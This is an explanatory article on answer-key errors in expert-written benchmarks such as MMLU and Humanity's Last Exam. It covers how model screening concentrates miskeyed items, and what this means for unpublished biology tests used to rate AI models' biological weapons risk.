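# Answer-key errors in expert-written science tests, and what they mean for unpublished biology questions

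## Answer keys, and why some biology tests are not published

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to an AI model to measure what it knows or can do. For the harder science benchmarks, specialists write the questions and the correct answers, and a program compares the model's answers with theirs. Developers publish the resulting percentages when they release a model. In biology, they also use them to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and what protections it needs before release.

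Specialists who write test questions sometimes get the answers wrong. Outside reviewers have found wrong or disputed answers in MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and in Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. They could check the answers because anyone can download and read both tests. But much of the testing for biological weapons risk relies on questions that few people outside the testing organisations and the AI developers can read.

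### Items, keys and scores

An *item* is one test question and everything needed to score it. Its central part is the *answer key*, or *key*, which is the answer the test's makers recorded as correct. Most large benchmarks are automated. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines this as scoring without a person judging each answer.

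In an ordinary multiple-choice item the key is a single letter. The biology tests that matter most here are stricter. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that builds many of them, runs four tests of biological knowledge. In three of them a list of statements follows each question, usually four to ten, and the model has to pick all the true ones and none of the false ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model that the company ran through these tests, gives the scoring rule as a formula:

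$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{S}_i = S_i\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, $S_i$ is the set of statements that the key for item $i$ lists as true, and $\hat{S}_i$ is the set that the model picked. The term in the sum is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise. A model that picks A and C when the key lists A, C and F scores 0 on the item, even if F is false and the item's writer misjudged it.

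The remaining test, World-Class Biology, takes free-form answers. Its key is a rubric that lists the points an answer must contain and the mistakes it must not make. Other AI models grade the answers. Reflection AI used three judge models and took the majority decision.

| Test | Subject | Items | Form of answer | Human specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshooting in virology laboratories | 279, of which 107 are text-only | Pick all true statements | 21.1% on the text-only items |
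| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Routine molecular biology methods | 200 | Pick all true statements | Median below 33% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Laboratory work with pathogens of high concern | 100 | Pick all true statements | Median below 31% |
| World-Class Biology (WCB) | Knowledge that only a few specialists have | 96 | Free text, scored with a rubric | Mean below 14% |

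The sizes are for the versions that Reflection AI used in 2026. The last column gives the *expert baseline*, the score of human specialists on the same test. Many of these specialists answered only the questions in their own field.

These calculations don't check whether the biology in the answer key is correct. A score is the share of items on which a model agrees with the key, so it measures knowledge only as far as the key is right. When the key is wrong, a model loses the point for a correct answer and gets it for repeating the question writer's mistake. The scores of the specialists in the last column could be wrong for the same reason.

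### Four defects in one question

Take an invented item from a beginners' microbiology course:

> A student dilutes a culture of yogurt bacteria 1,000-fold, spreads 0.1 mL of the dilution on a plate and counts 27 colonies the next day. Assuming that each colony grew from one cell, how many live bacteria did each mL of the original culture contain?

Twenty-seven colonies from 0.1 mL of the dilution means it contained 270 cells per mL. The original culture was a thousand times denser, so the answer in the key should be 270,000 cells per mL.

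Suppose the author forgot that the student had spread only a tenth of a millilitre, and recorded 27,000 as the answer. This is a *key error*, where the question is fine but the key is wrong for the question as written.

Now suppose the key is 270,000, but the author left the words "0.1 mL" out of the question. Because the question is incomplete, a solver who assumes the customary 0.1 mL will answer 270,000, while one who assumes a full millilitre will answer 27,000. An ambiguous question can also lead solvers to different answers, even when nothing has been left out. For example, "diluted 1:10" can mean one part in ten or one part added to ten. An item with a key error, an ambiguous question or missing information is a *flawed item*.

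Two microbiologists can disagree even when the question is complete and the arithmetic is right. Many laboratories accept a plate for counting if it has at least 25 colonies, while others require at least 30. For a plate with 27, one expert answers 270,000, the other answers that the plate does not support an estimate, and each stands by the answer after checking. That makes the question a *disputed item*. This example is close to an ambiguous question, because the question could have specified the counting rule. The distinction is clearer in troubleshooting questions, where the answer may depend on an expert's sense of what usually goes wrong in the lab, and adding a sentence to the question may not resolve the disagreement.

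Finally, the model may write "2.7 × 10⁵", which is the same number in scientific notation, and a program that compares characters may mark it wrong. This is a *grader error*. The question and key are both correct, so someone has to read the model's answer to find the problem.

Real tests contain grader errors of this kind. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, describe a problem about the tension in a rope around three balls. The model's answer was P/(3√6) and the key was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the scoring program gave the model zero. In the biology tests, the instructions used a placeholder beginning with a dollar sign to show models where to write their chosen letters. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the program then treated clear choices as missing answers. Reflection AI noticed the problem and removed the sign before scoring.

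Reviewers classify these defects differently. An *audit* is a later check of a test's items and keys by people or programs other than the item's author. Ansari and colleagues, a team led from Yale University, audited six physics tests. They grouped wrong keys, ambiguous wording and missing assumptions together as benchmark errors, and counted grader errors separately. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam and classified defects more finely, into 19 types, each attached to the problem, the final answer or the worked explanation. They also labeled some items "uncertain". An item could get this label because experts could not resolve a disagreement or because the team lacked the right specialist, so an uncertain item was not necessarily disputed.

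These choices affect what a quoted error rate means. For four of their six tests, Ansari and colleagues looked only at questions on which the graders had marked every attempt by one strong model, GPT-5.6-Sol, as wrong. In PHYBench, the test with the rope, most of those cases were grader errors. In UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, 18 of 22 were caused by errors in the question or the key. An error rate for PHYBench would therefore mostly reflect faults in its scoring program, while one for UGPhysics would mostly reflect faults in its questions and answers. Only the second kind of rate has much chance of applying to another test, because question writers in different fields can make similar mistakes, whereas a scoring program's faults are specific to that program.

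### Why some biology items stay closed

The obvious reason not to publish some biology tests is that they could help someone cause harm. A good test of laboratory troubleshooting lists the problems that stop people and gives checked solutions, and a malicious reader could use such a list to work with dangerous pathogens. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that they did not build a public test directly from sensitive information because doing so would make malicious actors more capable.

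Test writers also have a reason to keep harmless tests private, because published items can end up in the internet text that developers use to train models. A model trained on an item may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out, a problem known as contamination. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that keeping questions, answers or both private reduces this risk. For the same reason, NIST, the US standards agency, started a programme in 2026 that tests models on hidden datasets (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The programme's first subject is image analysis in fields such as quantum science, where weapons are not a concern.

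Both reasons are good, but in either case a specialist who cannot see a question cannot notice that its answer key is wrong.

Tests vary widely in how much of their content is public. WMDP, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, is public, so anyone can check its answer keys. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues removed sensitive and export-controlled material before publishing it, and they aimed for questions close to hazardous knowledge, such as its precursors and components, rather than questions about the knowledge itself. This makes the test less relevant to real-world risk. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found that WMDP questions often resemble a science quiz, and they considered VCT substantially more informative about that risk.

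VCT belongs to a middle group of tests, which their owners share on request or under conditions. SecureBio has published a paper describing how VCT works, but the items are not openly available. In an undated project document for a test of practical laboratory questions, SecureBio ruled out open access and reserved the right to publish nothing, publish a part, or grant access case by case. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists MBCT, HPCT and WCB as non-public. Developers can still use the tests. Besides Reflection AI's results for its Beam model, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) contains scores on VCT and HPCT for another model. Several companies can therefore run the same items, but running them does not by itself check the answer key.

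The most closed tests stay with a single developer, a contractor or a government. Ho and Berg mention an unpublished test of "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting" that OpenAI used for its o3 and o4-mini models. They wrote that they could do little more than trust the companies' statements about the many evaluations that developers describe in little detail. SecureBio belongs to a consortium, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, that is to develop custom biological evaluations for the European Commission. The questions will stay private unless the consortium and the Commission decide to share them.

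A *withheld item* here means a test question whose text and answer key are not published because the content could be hazardous. The term applies whether the owner shares the test under conditions or not at all.

### From a score to a risk judgement

Developers rate a model's biological risk by comparing its score with those of experts and other models, and by considering evidence from practical tasks and sometimes from trials with people. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" even though Beam scored 52% on the text-only part of VCT, more than twice the experts' 21.1%. It judged that Beam added nothing material to what comparable open models could already do. Developers also use ratings to choose safeguards. OpenAI treats the August 2026 release of GPT-5.6 Sol as High capability in biology and chemistry and protects it accordingly. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty",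 that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

Low scores are more informative in such judgements than high ones. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together. A wrong key marks correct answers as mistakes, which lowers the model's score and makes it look safer. This may matter less when the newest models are compared with humans, since GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human specialist on all four knowledge tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. It still matters when a developer draws conclusions from the distance between a score and 100%, or from a gap of a few points between two models.

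The mistakes in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam came to light because people who had no part in writing the questions worked through them and objected. Outsiders cannot check withheld biology questions in this way. Even specialists working to improve these tests may not see the questions. NTI (2026), a non-profit organisation concerned with nuclear and biological threats, has planned a working group on biological evaluations that will compare published taxonomies and threat models, but will neither request nor exchange non-public benchmark content. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for developers' reports, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) suggest that a developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in its report. At least one outside reader would then see the details. However, the standard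 deals with how well developers report their tests, so that reader could confirm the reporting without reworking the answers.

The public cannot count the errors in the answer keys of withheld biology questions, so how often those keys are wrong is not publicly known. It is also unclear whether error rates from public tests can be used as an estimate.

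## How wrong answers get into tests written by experts

A wrong key usually starts with one author's mistake and stays in the test if every later check misses it. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from questions by nearly 1,000 specialists, has one of the fullest public accounts of how a test's questions were written and checked. One step in HLE's process probably also made wrong keys more common, because it was much more likely to reject sound questions than miskeyed ones.

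### From a draft to a published question

HLE's organisers wanted questions that specialists could answer and AI models could not. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that each contributor had to supply a question, its answer and a rationale explaining the answer in detail. The rewards attracted people with rare knowledge, but they probably also encouraged contributors to write about the most obscure things they knew, where other people would struggle to notice a mistake. Contributors could even use their own unpublished research, so if they had misread an experiment, a reviewer could not look up the correct result.

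AI models attempted each draft question before any reviewer read it. Text-only questions went to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and questions with images went to four. GPT-4o also judged whether the models' answers matched the author's. A short-answer question could go forward only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the organisers allowed one model to be right, since it might have guessed. They logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

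This step, *model screening*, keeps only the draft items that current AI models answer "wrongly" according to the key. It removes easy questions. But the judge compared the models' answers only with the author's, so a question with a wrong key could pass because the models had answered it correctly. An ambiguous question could pass if the models' answers fit a different reading from the author's. A sound, easy question could also pass if the judge made a grader error. The organisers knew that the automatic judge sometimes rejected correct answers, so they told reviewers to check that the model really had answered wrongly.

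The 70,000 attempts may include several versions of the same question, since an author could change a question that the models had solved and try again. Phan and colleagues encouraged this when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and suggested changes such as adding answer options. Each change could introduce a mistake. If a change accidentally made the key wrong, the author would tend to stop revising, because the models would now be marked wrong even if they answered correctly.

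Each question that passed then received one to three reviews from people with a graduate degree in the field. Reviewers asked authors to explain jargon, tighten vague wording and drop questions without a single objective answer, so this step was much better suited to removing ambiguity than to finding wrong keys. Reviewers did not have to verify a rationale if that would take more than five minutes, and the organisers estimated three to five minutes for a whole review. The scores ran from 0 to 5 and mostly measured difficulty and academic level. A reviewer who doubted the answer could choose "unsure", but no score meant that the reviewer had solved the question and got the same result. Harder questions were therefore less likely to have had their keys checked.

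In 2026 the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published a later version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. It reports that reviews and revisions reduced the 13,000 questions to 6,000 candidates. Organisers and trained reviewers then approved the 2,500 public questions and a separate private set from these candidates. The rubric for this second round was again mainly about whether a question was difficult and interesting.

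Before release, the organisers also had students from leading US universities solve samples of the questions in full. There were two rounds, each covering 300 questions according to one version of the paper and 200 according to the other. This checked the keys only for the sampled questions. To find errors in the rest, the organisers looked for patterns among the problems, such as answers that depended on rounding or authors whose questions reviewers had often rejected, and removed or revised similar questions. Even so, they estimated that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of the public set.

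Finally, the organisers published the questions and asked the public to report wrong keys and serious wording errors. They checked each report themselves and consulted the question's author where that seemed useful. A public correction period can catch mistakes that need hours of work or rare knowledge to find, but only if someone with that knowledge happens to look. HLE's private set did not go through public correction.

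### Why screening concentrates wrong keys

Suppose that authors write 1,000 draft questions and get the key wrong in 50 of them. A model then attempts every question, and those it answers in line with the key are removed. If it solves 80% of the 950 sound questions, 760 are removed and 190 remain. All 50 miskeyed questions also remain, because the model gives either the correct answer, which the judge rejects, or a wrong answer that doesn't match the key. The test now has 240 questions, and 50 of them, or 21%, have a wrong key. That share rose from 5% because the screening removed only sound questions.

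In general, if a share $p$ of the drafts is miskeyed and the model solves a share $a$ of the sound ones, the miskeyed share among the survivors is about

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-a)}$$

When a test keeps only the draft questions that a model is marked wrong on, all the miskeyed drafts survive, along with the sound drafts the model failed to solve. If 5% of drafts are miskeyed and the model solves 95% of the sound ones, the test keeps the miskeyed 5% and another 4.75% that are sound, so 51% of its keys are wrong.

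| Miskeyed drafts before screening | Model solves 50% of sound drafts | Model solves 80% | Model solves 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 9% | 29% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 51% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |

If the model used for screening solves a fraction $a$ of the sound drafts, the screen multiplies the odds that a question is miskeyed by $1/(1-a)$. That factor is 5 for a model that solves 80% of them and 20 for one that solves 95%. If authors keep writing drafts of the same difficulty and accuracy but screen them with a stronger model, a larger share of the remaining questions will be miskeyed. They can write harder questions to compensate, but they will probably make more mistakes in those.

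The formula can't give HLE's error rate, because nobody has published the share of drafts with a wrong key or the share of sound drafts that the models solved. But a screen that keeps a share $f$ of the drafts can multiply the error rate by at most $1/f$, which happens when every miskeyed draft survives. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed HLE's screen, or 19%, so if each attempt counts as a draft, the screen could have made wrong keys at most about five times as common.

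All of this assumes that the model almost never gives the same wrong answer as the key. That is reasonable when the answer is a number or a formula, because independent mistakes rarely produce the same answer. It is less reasonable for multiple choice, where a model guessing among five options will pick the wrong key about a fifth of the time. The assumption also fails if the author and the model share a misconception, perhaps from the same outdated textbook. If the model matches a wrong key with probability $m$, the odds that the key is wrong grow by a factor of $(1-m)/(1-a)$. The screen still raises the share of wrong keys as long as $m$ is smaller than $a$.

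*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) gives some idea of how large $m$ can get. One reward model, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with the wrong labels in existing benchmarks 78% of the time, while its peers did so 38% of the time. In the example with 1,000 drafts, a match rate of 38% would lower the final share of wrong keys from 21% to 14%. A rate of 78% would lower it to about 5.5%, so the screen would have done almost no harm. These rates are probably too high for HLE. Reward models often compare ready-made responses, which makes chance agreement common, and the 78% may mean that the model had trained on the benchmark, which is impossible with newly written questions.

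### Measurements on photographs and medical questions

Testing the formula requires a large set of items whose answer keys people have already rechecked. Image recognition has one in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Each picture has one of 1,000 labels, which serves as its answer key. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which two groups of annotators had relabelled. The main results rely on the newer relabelling, ReImageNet, whose annotators started from scratch and drew a box around every noticeable object. Guo counted an original label as wrong if none of the boxed objects belonged to its class. By this criterion, 11.1% of the labels were wrong.

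Guo then kept only the pictures that image classifiers got wrong. One older classifier got a quarter of the pictures wrong, and 28% of those had a wrong label. A set of 66 classifiers all failed on 1,892 pictures, and 61% of those had a wrong label. Such a screen is meant to find correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier could name anything that was there, but only 11% of the 1,892 pictures fit that description. In the other relabelling, where people accepted or rejected labels that models had proposed, the share of wrong labels also rose, from a higher starting point of 15.7% to 69%.

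Guo also ranked the pictures by how little confidence the classifiers had in the recorded label, a common way to find labelling mistakes. Among the lowest-confidence pictures, Guo took as many as the strictest screen had kept. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, and the screen had also kept 77% of them. People who build a hard benchmark with a screen therefore score models on mostly the same pictures that people cleaning up a dataset would recheck.

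These experiments replayed screens on ImageNet. Guo also checked a published benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, which was built from pictures that one model could not classify in any of 324 cropped versions. About half of its 10,980 pictures come from ImageNet, and 32% of those that Guo could check against ReImageNet had no correct label. The rest are mostly sketches and photographs from other collections, which nobody had independently relabelled. One volunteer therefore judged 200 of them without seeing any model's answer, could decide on 143, and found 41% of those mislabelled. This is one person's estimate, and it may be too low, since the volunteer missed 4 of 14 wrong labels on control pictures, or too high if some of the photographs were simply hard to recognise.

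Some screened benchmarks had far fewer errors. In ImageNet-A, which also consists of pictures that a model got wrong, the volunteer found 10% wrong labels, no more than in ImageNet itself. The model chose among 200 classes instead of 1,000, which made the screen less likely to select mislabeled pictures, and people afterwards picked out the clear pictures of single objects. Guo expected more disputed answers in AdVQA, a set of picture questions written to fool models, than in an ordinary set, but found fewer (10.5% against 19.2%). Its makers had removed questions that annotators judged invalid. Human checks after the screen may therefore remove many of the errors that screening concentrates. But people could check those pictures at a glance, and HLE's reviewers could not check a graduate-level chemistry problem that quickly.

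The percentages from Guo's study do not apply to science exams. ImageNet started with 11.1% wrong labels, and nobody knows the figure for expert drafts. Many photographs show several objects, so the recorded label may be one of several defensible answers, whereas exam writers try to allow only one. Classifiers choose from a fixed list, while most HLE questions ask for a short free answer. Guo also fitted a curve to predict the share of wrong labels from the share of pictures that pass the screen. On two other photograph collections, it was off by about 10 percentage points on average, mostly because the pictures that passed the strictest screens included more wrong labels than predicted. The mechanism does apply to exams, because it depends only on models failing miskeyed items more often than sound ones.

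Some evidence comes from written medical exam questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 3,076 public medical questions to twelve models. All twelve disagreed with the answer key on 107 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models gave the same answer. One question asked whether a score called the Barthel index alone is an adequate measure of how stroke patients fare. The key was "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". Nananukul and Kejriwal then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, review the keys. It judged 65 of the 107 (61%) wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Among 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed with each other, it objected to only 60 (13%).

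The formula predicts this, but the evidence is weaker than Guo's. No doctors checked the 107 keys, and models that learned from similar texts, including the reviewing model, can make the same mistake. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore describe the questions as worth reviewing, not as confirmed errors.

### Several statements in one question

Some question formats multiply mistakes before any screening. In the "select all that apply" items of the biology tests, one misjudged statement makes the whole key wrong. If each of $k$ statements has a chance $q$ of being miskeyed, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that the item has a wrong key is

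$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If we assume an author has a 3% chance of misjudging each statement, the chance of at least one mistake in a five-statement item is $1-0.97^5$, or 14%. With ten statements it is 26%. To keep the share of wrong five-statement items to 3%, an author has to judge about 99.4% of statements correctly.

Assuming that mistakes are independent somewhat overestimates the share of wrong questions. An author who misunderstands a topic may misjudge three statements in the same question, so the same number of mistakes spoils fewer questions. If all the mistakes fell in the same few questions, only 3% of questions would be wrong. The true figure for such an author would lie between 3% and 14%.

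Screening out the items that a model answers correctly would raise the share with wrong keys. If 14% of the drafts were miskeyed and the model solved 80% of the sound ones, about 45% of the surviving items would have a wrong key. Most miskeyed items would survive because five statements allow 32 combinations of true and false, so a model is unlikely to match a wrong key by luck. But all-or-nothing scoring makes these items hard for models, and a model that solves fewer sound items removes fewer of them, which weakens the effect. How far this applies to the withheld biology items depends on how their makers screened them.

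### Solving the question again after the models disagree

Authors can catch some of these mistakes before release. In spring 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions without payment, most of them during a three-day workshop in Leipzig. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which also used models to screen questions, though less strictly than HLE did. Five models attempted each question, and a question could go forward if at most three of them gave the author's answer.

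After this screen, the author had to write out a full solution, with references, that led to the answer already on record. Its only purpose was to make authors think their own question through. The models never saw it, and it did not affect the scoring. In several cases the author found a mistake while writing the solution and corrected the answer. Many authors also changed questions, and sometimes answers, after reading the models' replies.

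HLE also required written explanations, so the written solution alone doesn't explain why the Leipzig procedure caught mistakes. The timing may have helped, because the Leipzig question writers wrote their solutions after seeing the models' answers, when they had a specific reason to doubt their own. Their solutions could also rely only on publicly accessible work, so a colleague could follow every step. Stump and colleagues do not say exactly how many answers changed at this stage, and they had no comparison group that skipped the written solution.

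The procedure missed some problems. After the workshop, an AI review flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 mostly minor wording changes and the removal of three questions. The authors then corrected four more answers while further models were attempting the test. Three of the corrected answers matched those that GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, had already given. Under HLE's screening rule, the model's disagreement with the old key would have counted as a sign that those questions were hard.

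A mathematician can check an answer by repeating the derivation. A biologist who writes a troubleshooting question can also write out the reasoning, and may catch a miscalculated dilution or two statements that contradict each other. But if the answer depends on a belief about what usually goes wrong in one laboratory, writing out the solution again won't test that belief. Testing it would take a second specialist or an experiment.

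## Audits of MMLU and of later biology and medicine tests

The share of bad questions that auditors find in a published test depends on where the questions came from and which ones they recheck. MMLU is the easiest case to interpret because its auditors picked questions at random. Several later audits in biology and medicine concentrated on questions that models had got wrong, so their percentages are not directly comparable with MMLU's.

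### Where MMLU's questions came from

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), published in 2021, has 14,042 test questions, each with four options. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions from freely available online sources, rather than commissioning them from specialists, as the organisers of HLE later did.

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) traced many of the questions to their sources. Most of the faulty virology questions seem to come from the textbook *Human Virology*. The college chemistry questions came from textbooks and standardised exams, and the machine learning questions from exam papers, assignments and online quizzes.

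A question of this kind can go wrong even if its original author got the answer right. In college chemistry, questions that ran over several lines often broke apart during copying, so part of the question became option A and the real option D disappeared. Some chemistry keys differed from the answer in the source, and Gema and colleagues could not find out why. One econometrics question asked about "equation 16" without including the equation. Sources can also disagree. For a question about how corrupt Ethiopians thought their political parties were in 2013, one public dataset seemed to support the key and another contradicted it.

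### Rechecking 5,700 questions

Fourteen of the paper's authors rechecked 100 questions drawn at random from each of the 57 subjects. For each question, an annotator first decided whether the question was clear and complete, and then whether the options were. If both were, the annotator decided whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether the key named that option.

To determine the correct answer, annotators searched the web for the exact question and its options. If they found the source, they checked its answer but still had to judge whether to accept it. If they couldn't find the source, they looked for evidence in textbooks, on government websites or from bodies such as the World Health Organization. The rechecked set is called MMLU-Redux.

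| Type of error | How it can arise | Estimated share of MMLU | Virology, of 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | The question refers to text that is missing | 2.47% | 14 |
| Unclear options | Copying splits one option into two | 0.44% | 2 |
| No correct option | Someone drops the right option when cutting five to four | 0.62% | 4 |
| More than one correct option | Another option means the same as the right one | 1.54% | 4 |
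| Wrong key | The key names the wrong letter | 1.42% | 33 |
| All errors | | 6.49% | 57 |

Gema and colleagues gave larger subjects more weight in their 6.49% estimate because MMLU's subjects range from 100 to 1,534 questions. In professional law, the largest subject, 18 of the 100 sampled questions were flawed, which would make law the source of about three in ten flawed questions in the whole test. The law questions are based on US law but don't specify it, and 11 of the 18 flawed ones had more than one correct option.

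Only about a fifth of the estimated errors are wrong keys under the table's narrow definition. A question with no correct option also has a wrong key, since any letter would be wrong. Counting both, about 2% of MMLU's questions have a key error, so quoting the 6.49% as the share of wrong answers in MMLU overstates it roughly threefold.

### The virology figure

The annotators checked 100 of MMLU's 166 virology questions and found 57 flawed. In 37 of those, the key was wrong or no option was correct. Because the sample covers 60% of the subject, random sampling adds an uncertainty of only about six percentage points either way.

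The estimated error rates also depend on the annotators' judgement. For five of the subjects with many errors, three annotators labelled the same questions, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for complete agreement. On whether a question had any error, kappa was 0.95 in college chemistry and 1.0 in formal logic, but only 0.67 in virology. If two annotators each flag 57% of the questions, a kappa of 0.67 means they disagree on about one question in six.

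Still, many of the wrong virology keys belonged to easy questions, such as one that asked for the description of a pandemic. In another question, the answer marked correct was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Gema and colleagues suspect that the answers were separated from their questions when someone extracted them from the textbook. MMLU's other biology and medicine questions support this explanation.

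| MMLU subject | Questions in the test | Flawed, of 100 checked | Wrong key, of 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 57 | 33 |
| High school biology | 310 | 5 | 2 |
| College medicine | 173 | 4 | 1 |
| College biology | 144 | 2 | 1 |
| Anatomy | 135 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical knowledge | 265 | 1 | 0 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 1 | 0 |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| College chemistry | 100 | 25 | 21 |
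| High school chemistry | 203 | 1 | 0 |

Across the seven biology and medicine subjects other than virology, annotators found 14 flawed questions in 700, or 2%. The two chemistry subjects show the same contrast. If correct answers were unusually hard to write in virology, medical genetics and college medicine should have had more errors too. The 57% rate in virology mostly reflects one faulty import of questions, so it is weak evidence of how often virologists get answers wrong when they write new questions.

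The 2% may also leave out mistakes in the original sources. Annotators who find a question's source can easily see when MMLU's key differs from it. They are less likely to notice when the source itself is wrong, especially in a specialised field, because they would have to overrule the book. MMLU-Redux is therefore better at finding copying mistakes than experts' mistakes, but only experts' mistakes matter for a test that specialists write from scratch.

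### How the rankings moved

Gema and colleagues also compared how ten leading models of the time scored on all the questions and on the sound ones alone. In virology, the models scored between 55% and 60% on all the questions and between 86% and 93% on the sound ones. The scores on all the questions therefore badly understated what these models knew about viruses.

The ranking changed less than it first appears. Gema and colleagues report that one model, Llama 3.1 405B, rose from 16th to first, but the 16th place was on a public leaderboard of more than 50 models, while the first place was among the ten models. Within the ten, it rose from eighth to joint first with three others, and GPT-4 fell from joint third to last. Only 43 virology questions were sound, so the scores, which ranged from 86% to 93%, differed by at most three correct answers (37 to 40). Removing the bad questions corrected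 the general level of the scores but left too few questions to rank the models.

In professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues see this as possible evidence of memorisation, since a model should not be able to reproduce a wrong key by reasoning. This argument would be convincing for virology, where most flawed questions have a wrong key. But 9 of the 13 flawed questions in formal logic, and most of those in law, had more than one correct option. The key may be one of the correct options, so a model can match it without having seen it.

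The team also tried to automate the checking, with poor results. The best combination, Claude 3 Opus (a 2024 model) with passages from Wikipedia, flagged 83% of the flawed questions, but roughly five out of six of the questions it flagged were sound.

### A model checks medical exam questions

By 2026, models had become better at this. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 review medical questions from four public tests. Three of the tests draw on licensing exams, entrance exams or an exam-preparation website. The fourth asks whether a study's abstract supports an answer of yes, no or maybe.

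The review covered 612 questions: 107 that all twelve models had missed, 445 on which the four leading models had disagreed, and 60 drawn at random from those that every model had solved. Nananukul and Kejriwal shuffled the three groups together and hid the models' answers. The auditor chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, checked every objection, and an objection stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. Of the 136 initial objections, 125 stood.

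The auditor judged that only 22 of the 125 questions had a wrong key, while 3 had an outdated key, 37 had an equally defensible second answer, and 63 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Typing errors had garbled the options in some entrance-exam questions, and one question referred to a figure missing from the dataset. In the test based on abstracts, many disagreements were over whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe".

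When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all 125 questions, every model's score rose by two to three percentage points. The ranking of the twelve models stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models were no longer tied. The ranking was stable partly because all twelve models had missed the same 65 of the removed questions, which had lowered their scores equally. The tie broke because one DeepSeek model had matched the key on 19 of the remaining 60 questions and the other had matched it on 28.

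Nananukul and Kejriwal hired a veterinarian to check 50 decisions by their grading model. The veterinarian was the only person who looked at any of the answer keys, and flagged two of the 50 keys as possibly wrong.

### Specialists check newly written biology questions

The multiple-choice questions in BioEVAL, a bioengineering test, are closer to the withheld biology items because specialists wrote them for the test. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 research groups produced 380 such questions. The question writers explained why each option was right or wrong, and their own groups reviewed the questions. A central team then checked them again for clarity and correct keys.

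After 21 models had taken the test, the organisers picked 40 questions for another check. Half were the questions that the fewest models had answered correctly (at most three models per question), and the other half were questions that all 21 had answered correctly. Specialists from across the groups received the 40 in random order, without knowing which half each came from, and cast 231 votes on whether to keep, revise or remove them.

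They recommended changes to 16 of the 20 hardest questions, including the removal of two. They also wanted to revise 5 of the 20 easiest. The organisers withheld all 21 and recalculated the scores on the remaining 359.

This round rechecked only 40 of the 380 questions, so the 21 flawed ones don't establish an error rate of 5.5% (21 in 380). If the other 340 needed revision only as often as the easiest 20 did, another 85 would be flawed. That is a rough guess, since 5 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

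"Revise" is also a milder verdict than "wrong key". The reviewers mostly objected to vague wording, to superlatives such as "least important", and to questions with more than one defensible answer. All 21 models had matched the key on the five easy questions, so the flaws there had not lowered any model's score. Still, after two rounds of review by specialists, other specialists wanted to change many of the questions.

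### What happens when auditors check only the misses

Auditors have good reason to start with the questions that models miss, because wrong answer keys are more common among them. For the same reason, the error rate in those questions overstates the rate for the whole test.

Suppose the 1,000 drafts from the screening example, 50 of them miskeyed, had gone into a test unscreened. The model again solves 80% of the sound questions, but this time it also happens to match 5 of the wrong keys. The scoring program then marks it wrong on 190 sound questions and 45 miskeyed ones. An auditor who rechecks only these 235 questions, and makes no mistakes, finds that 19% have a wrong key, compared with 5% of the whole test.

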